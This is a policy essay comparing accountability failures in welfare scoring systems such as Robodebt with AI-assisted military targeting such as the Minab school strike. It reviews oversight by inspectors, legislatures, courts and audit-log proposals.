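Welfare offices and targeting cells can fail in similar ways. Ministers approved Robodebt relying on a document that officials had signed, and the officers who approved the Minab strike appear to have relied on a file that several reviewers had already passed. People trusted an old database entry because it was in the system. The Dutch official who received a high score without reasons could sign the file but had little to check, and an officer who sees only the entry behind a target is in the same position.

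The lessons of the civilian inquiries about these faults apply almost unchanged to armed forces. Someone has to look at evidence that earlier reviewers did not use and know how old each record is. The inquiries' other lessons depend on a claimant who can complain, a payslip that survives or a court that can read the file, and these are often missing in war.

| Feature | Public-sector scoring | Military AI | Effect on accountability in the military |
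|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on earlier checks | Officials trust another office's assurance | Reviewers trust the target file | About the same |
| What counts as a mistake | Demanding money from someone who does not owe it | Attacking a wrong target, but not every civilian death | Worse for deaths near a real target |
| The person harmed | Can appeal and recover the money | Is often dead, or lives under another government | Worse |
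| Opponent and time | Some fraud, and weeks to check | Deliberate deception, and sometimes only seconds | Worse in urgent defence, similar in planned attacks |
| Learning the truth later | Employers and banks keep records | Evidence is often destroyed or out of reach | Worse |
| Access to evidence | Courts and inquiries can compel it | Much of it is secret | Worse unless the forum has clearance |
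| Who investigates | The agency at first, outsiders later | Often only the armed force | Worse |
| Who decided | Often nobody in particular | A commander | Better |
| Power to punish | Weak, and often lost when an official leaves | A criminal code for soldiers | Better on paper |

### Lawful killing and missing appeals

If a welfare agency demands $5,000 from a person who owes nothing, the demand is a mistake, and a tribunal can establish that from payslips. In war, a civilian's death need not be a mistake. The law allows an attack on a military target even if planners expect it to kill civilians nearby, as long as the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a strike on a rocket launcher kills four people in the house next door. The planners may have expected four deaths and judged them acceptable, or they may have expected none because the software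 underestimated the blast or the family came home early. The death toll is the same either way, so to tell these cases apart an investigator needs the estimate that planners made before the strike, which the armed force holds.

This makes the diffusion of accountability worse, because everyone involved can say there is nothing to answer for. The problem is much smaller when an army attacks the wrong object. A school in ordinary use is not a lawful target, so investigators of a strike like the one in Minab can start asking about fault as readily as a tribunal reviewing a false debt.

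The lack of an appeal matters more. Appeals did not stop Robodebt quickly, but tribunals kept rejecting income averaging, and their decisions later helped show what the department had reason to know. In 1984 the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz called this kind of oversight a fire alarm, because legislators wait for someone to complain. They contrasted it with police patrols, in which overseers look for problems themselves, and argued that legislators prefer alarms because patrols take more resources. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to secret military operations.

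After a wrong strike, surviving relatives may not know which army fired, let alone where to complain. Journalists and groups such as Airwars report these strikes instead, but they depend on videos, satellite images and access to the site, so a wrong strike on a remote farmhouse may go unreported. An armed force therefore needs checks that don't depend on complaints, such as an inspector who reopens the files on randomly chosen strikes. It also can't rely on the civilian practice of acting first and correcting mistakes on appeal, because an appeal can't reverse a death.

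### Deception, haste and unknown error rates

Welfare agencies also deal with people who lie, but they can wait a month for a bank statement. A military officer may not have that long to find out whether an enemy has built a dummy launcher or hidden a real one beside a clinic. An officer who checks carefully can still be fooled, and the deceiver then bears much of the responsibility. But a careless officer can also blame the deception, and the body reviewing the decision may find that excuse hard to disprove.

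Lack of time is a much better excuse for a ship's crew with a minute to judge an approaching aircraft than for staff planning an attack on a fixed building. Urgency therefore differs more between these two kinds of military decision than between armies and welfare offices.

Armies also rarely learn how often they are wrong. Michigan could review its automatic fraud findings years later because the records still existed. After an air strike, the building is gone and the neighbours may have fled. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes, establishes what happened in 100 of them, and finds that 20 hit the wrong target. The error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if the other 900 were all correct, to 92 per cent, if they were all wrong. The army can't assume that the other 900 had the same 20 per cent error rate, because it probably investigated the strikes that someone had complained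 about.

Green's rule that an agency should prove its oversight works before it adopts an algorithm is harder to apply under these conditions. An army can test its reviewers in exercises where it knows the right answers, but it has no reliable record of its performance in real operations to compare with the results. CongressDocket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, an unofficial summary, describes a Senate bill that would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. The defence secretary could waive the ban after certifying, among other things, that the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators in equivalent conditions. Without reliable records from real operations, the secretary could probably support that claim only with results from a test range.

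Congress may start to collect better data. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House version proposes a programme to track AI incidents. Near misses are especially useful because the target is still intact, so investigators can find out what it was. However, the Senate text makes a Pentagon test office responsible for checking that the weapons work, and the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

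### What armed forces have that welfare agencies lack

In some respects, an army is much better placed to hold individuals accountable than the Australian welfare department was. The army records each change of command, so an investigator can establish who commanded a unit at a given time. A superior can remove that commander without proving a crime. Retirement also offers less protection than it did to the officials behind Robodebt, because an American career officer who draws military retired pay remains subject to military law.

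Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and under the Rome Statute a soldier who obeys one can't use the order as a defence. Lawyers are also more directly involved in military decisions. Additional Protocol I obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and a military lawyer often reviews the particular target before an attack. The early legal advice on Robodebt, by contrast, concerned a general scheme, and ministers never considered it.

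These arrangements give real protection against deliberate crimes, but much less against the mistakes that AI systems make or pass on. Anyone can see that an order to shoot prisoners is unlawful, but an order to strike a building looks lawful to both the pilot and the lawyer if the file wrongly describes it as a naval facility. A soldier can't disobey an order because of an error he can't see, and a high confidence score makes the order look more reliable than it is.

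### Whether hierarchy concentrates responsibility in practice

In 1956 Israeli border police killed nearly 50 Arab villagers in Kafr Qasim who were returning from work, unaware of a new curfew. A military court convicted eight of the police, including officers, and held that the order to shoot was so plainly illegal that a "black flag" flew over it. The authorities then shortened the sentences, and all eight were free within a few years. The brigade commander who had imposed the curfew received a token fine.

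Australia's inquiry into killings by its special forces in Afghanistan can be compared with Robodebt, a civilian case from the same country. The inspector-general of the armed forces reported in 2020 that there was credible information that 25 current or former soldiers had been involved in the unlawful killing of 39 people. The inquiry placed criminal responsibility mainly on patrol commanders, who were typically sergeants and corporals. It found no evidence that the officers above them had known about the killings, but held some of those officers morally responsible for what happened under their command. In 2024 the defence minister withdrew medals from a small number of them.

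Hierarchy helps a forum find the person it should question, but penalties seem to get lighter further up the chain of command. Both cases involved deliberate killing, for which military criminal law is strongest, so punishment might be lighter after an honest mistake. The Kunduz hospital strike is some evidence against that pattern, since the military disciplined a general and 15 others for it.

AI also moves part of the work outside the hierarchy. The commander still decides to strike, but an engineer at a supplier may have decided how the software ranks targets, and another agency may maintain the database. The commander cannot discipline either of them. An army's hierarchy therefore makes it easier than in a welfare agency to hold someone accountable for the decision to attack, but not much easier to hold anyone accountable for the information behind it.

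### Inspectors, legislators and judges

Commanders answer first to their superiors, so it matters whether anyone outside the chain of command can reopen a case. The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. Brest reported that the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the aid agency USAID would begin a comprehensive review of the Iran war (*Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*, 2026). Inspectors general can read secret files and interview staff. They can't punish anyone, though a critical finding may lead Congress or a prosecutor to act.

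The law limits the independence of the Pentagon's inspector general. The defence secretary may stop the inspector general from pursuing certain investigations, including those involving sensitive operational plans, if this is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress, and the secretary must give reasons. The president can also remove the inspector general, and President Trump dismissed the incumbent in January 2025.

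Congress routinely receives some information about autonomous weapons through the notices and annual reports listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A waiver notice must arrive within 30 days and explain the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The bill that created the annual report also called for a list of weapons that officials had refused to approve, as DefenseScoop (2024) noted before it passed. A committee could use that list to see whether the review ever stops a weapon. Because these reporting duties cover only what the directive covers, Congress would not normally learn from them how the Pentagon uses targeting software such as Maven.

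After the Minab school strike, many legislators asked the right questions but could not compel an answer. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026) reports that 46 senators had sent a similar letter a day earlier. In July more than two dozen senators wrote again and asked for the findings within a week. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing and there were no updates, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

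A letter from legislators is not a forum in Bovens's sense, because the recipient can decline to explain without consequence. A committee's majority, however, can issue subpoenas. Jack Reed, who signed the July letter, and Adam Smith are in line to chair the two armed services committees, Greenberg Traurig reports. Legislators can also withhold money. Truthdig's opinion piece *Release the Minab Report* describes a bipartisan attempt by senators to freeze 75 per cent of Defence Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over the military's civilian-harm investigations. The freeze would put pressure on the official who controls the report, whether or not he contributed to the mistake.

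Even a parliament with strong powers depends on what ministers tell it. In June 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives stored there destroyed much of the surrounding area, killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch defence minister told parliament that month that she knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian deaths, although the Americans had already told her ministry that civilians had probably died. Parliament learned of the Dutch role from journalists in 2019. It also learned of the childcare scandal largely from the press, so this failure is not unique to the military, but secrecy made it easier.

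#### How far courts defer

American judges have mostly declined to examine military mistakes. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, having linked it to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, saying the government was wrong. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because judges would have had to decide whether the attack was justified, which the court considered a question for the elected branches. In 2017 the same court dismissed a suit over a drone strike that killed two Yemenis. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but wrote that congressional oversight "is a joke" and doubted that anyone else would check the power that courts had declined to review.

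Courts' deference to government secrecy claims goes back to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had asked for the accident report on a bomber crash that killed their husbands, all civilian engineers. The air force said releasing the report would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. In 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that details of how the bomber worked might have been sensitive at the time.

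Courts have good reasons to defer somewhat to the military. Judges are not trained to choose targets, and an enemy could learn from an open trial how to avoid detection. But a judge can read a document in private, and courts elsewhere have gone further. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that targeted killings were subject to judicial review and required a thorough, independent investigation after each attack, covering how precisely the army had identified the target. The ruling undermines the claim that courts cannot set such a requirement, though it does not prove that the later investigations were good.

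### The proposal to notify legislatures within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues want governments to inform a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous systems for offensive cyber operations. The requirement would apply when the system can act without a person approving each action and the operation might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

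The notice would confirm that the government had documented who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the secret evidence behind them. The committee could question the people who conducted the review in closed session, then publish a redacted summary. The questioning is meant to prevent empty compliance, since it is much easier for officials to write a misleading page than to keep a false story consistent under examination. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this idea in secret oversight.

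They also compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. By their count, five of the six have legal access to secret material, but at most one could lawfully receive the proposed notice. Australian law bars its committee from reviewing particular operations. In Britain, both the committee and the prime minister must be satisfied that an operation is over, so the prime minister can block an inquiry into their own government. The American intelligence committees could receive the notice only for operations conducted under intelligence law, not for those run by the military.

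To check their ratings, Malik and colleagues had three instances of a language model rate the same bodies. The model's ratings matched theirs exactly only 53 per cent of the time, but it also rated one of the six bodies as qualifying. Instances of the same model may well make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence. The comparison also focuses mainly on intelligence committees, which are not always the right bodies for military AI. Germany gets a lower rating because its intelligence committee does not oversee the army's cyber forces, although the German parliament's defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry.

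The proposed reform borrows from Canada, where a minister can block review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the block ends with the operation. Malik and colleagues would let ministers delay the committee's review on these terms, but not delay notifying the committee. American law already includes part of what they propose. The Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of operations to kill or capture particular people, and it reports offensive cyber operations in quarterly briefings.

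The drafting needs work because one version of the trigger depends on the government's own finding about the commander. The paper defines that finding to include a failure to take reasonable measures against unlawful use, so a government would in effect have to accuse its own officer before the duty applied. Malik and colleagues recognise that an executive could avoid making the finding. They propose attaching the duty to the authorisation itself, which also removes the awkward definition.

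Even then, the proposal would not have covered Minab, because a person formally approves each strike that Maven helps to plan. Extending the proposal to targeting software would be worthwhile, but the notice would have to arrive early enough. At the rate of the first day in Iran, Central Command could have struck 3,000 targets before a committee received a notice about the campaign. If the army had to notify the committee when it first fielded the software, the committee would be notified much earlier but would not know how the army planned to use it. To be useful, the notice would also need to state how many targets commanders intended to approve each day and how many people would check them, and the army would need to update it before a large campaign.

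Notifying legislators could also spread responsibility more widely. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, received a secret briefing on a surveillance programme. He wrote to the vice-president that he could not consult staff or lawyers and so felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. His position was like that of a reviewer who can approve a decision but has no means of checking it. If legislators are notified but have no staff who can examine the notice, the government can later say that the legislators knew and did not object.

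### Building the record into the system

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same technical scheme for companies, government departments and armed forces. A register would tie each AI system to an identified legal person, such as a ministry. The system's permissions would be written as clauses that software can apply. Before the system acted, the software would allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a person, and record the result.

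For defence, the proposed scheme builds on Australian policy, which requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI and a written record whenever that accountability is transferred. A transfer would take effect only once the system had recorded it, so an inquiry years later could establish who was accountable on a particular day. The record would also identify the data on which each attack was based.

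The scheme is less convincing as a way to prevent mistakes. It would reject intelligence data that fail a check of origin or integrity, and Blycha and colleagues say that an attack would then rely "only on verified data". But the check can show only that a record came from the stated source and that nobody has altered it since. An authentic entry that wrongly described a school as a military building would pass. Requiring several officers to authorise an attack would not help if they all relied on that entry.

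Software can enforce a boundary or a time limit fairly easily. A rule for whether expected civilian deaths would be excessive is much harder to write in advance, because the answer depends on the attack's military value at that moment. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to later work, and its military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone. It lists empirical validation among its open questions. Nooriam, the company that develops the protocols, currently controls their specification and certification, so an armed force should want independent tests before adopting them.

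The civilian and military versions differ most in who can see the records. The paper proposes a register independent of whoever deploys the system, but only the relevant parties could see the full log of the system's actions. An injured company might be one of those parties in a contract dispute, but a victim's family would not be after an air strike, and the armed force could hold the only complete copy. A legislature that adopted the scheme would therefore need to give an inspector outside the chain of command the right to read the log without the force's permission.
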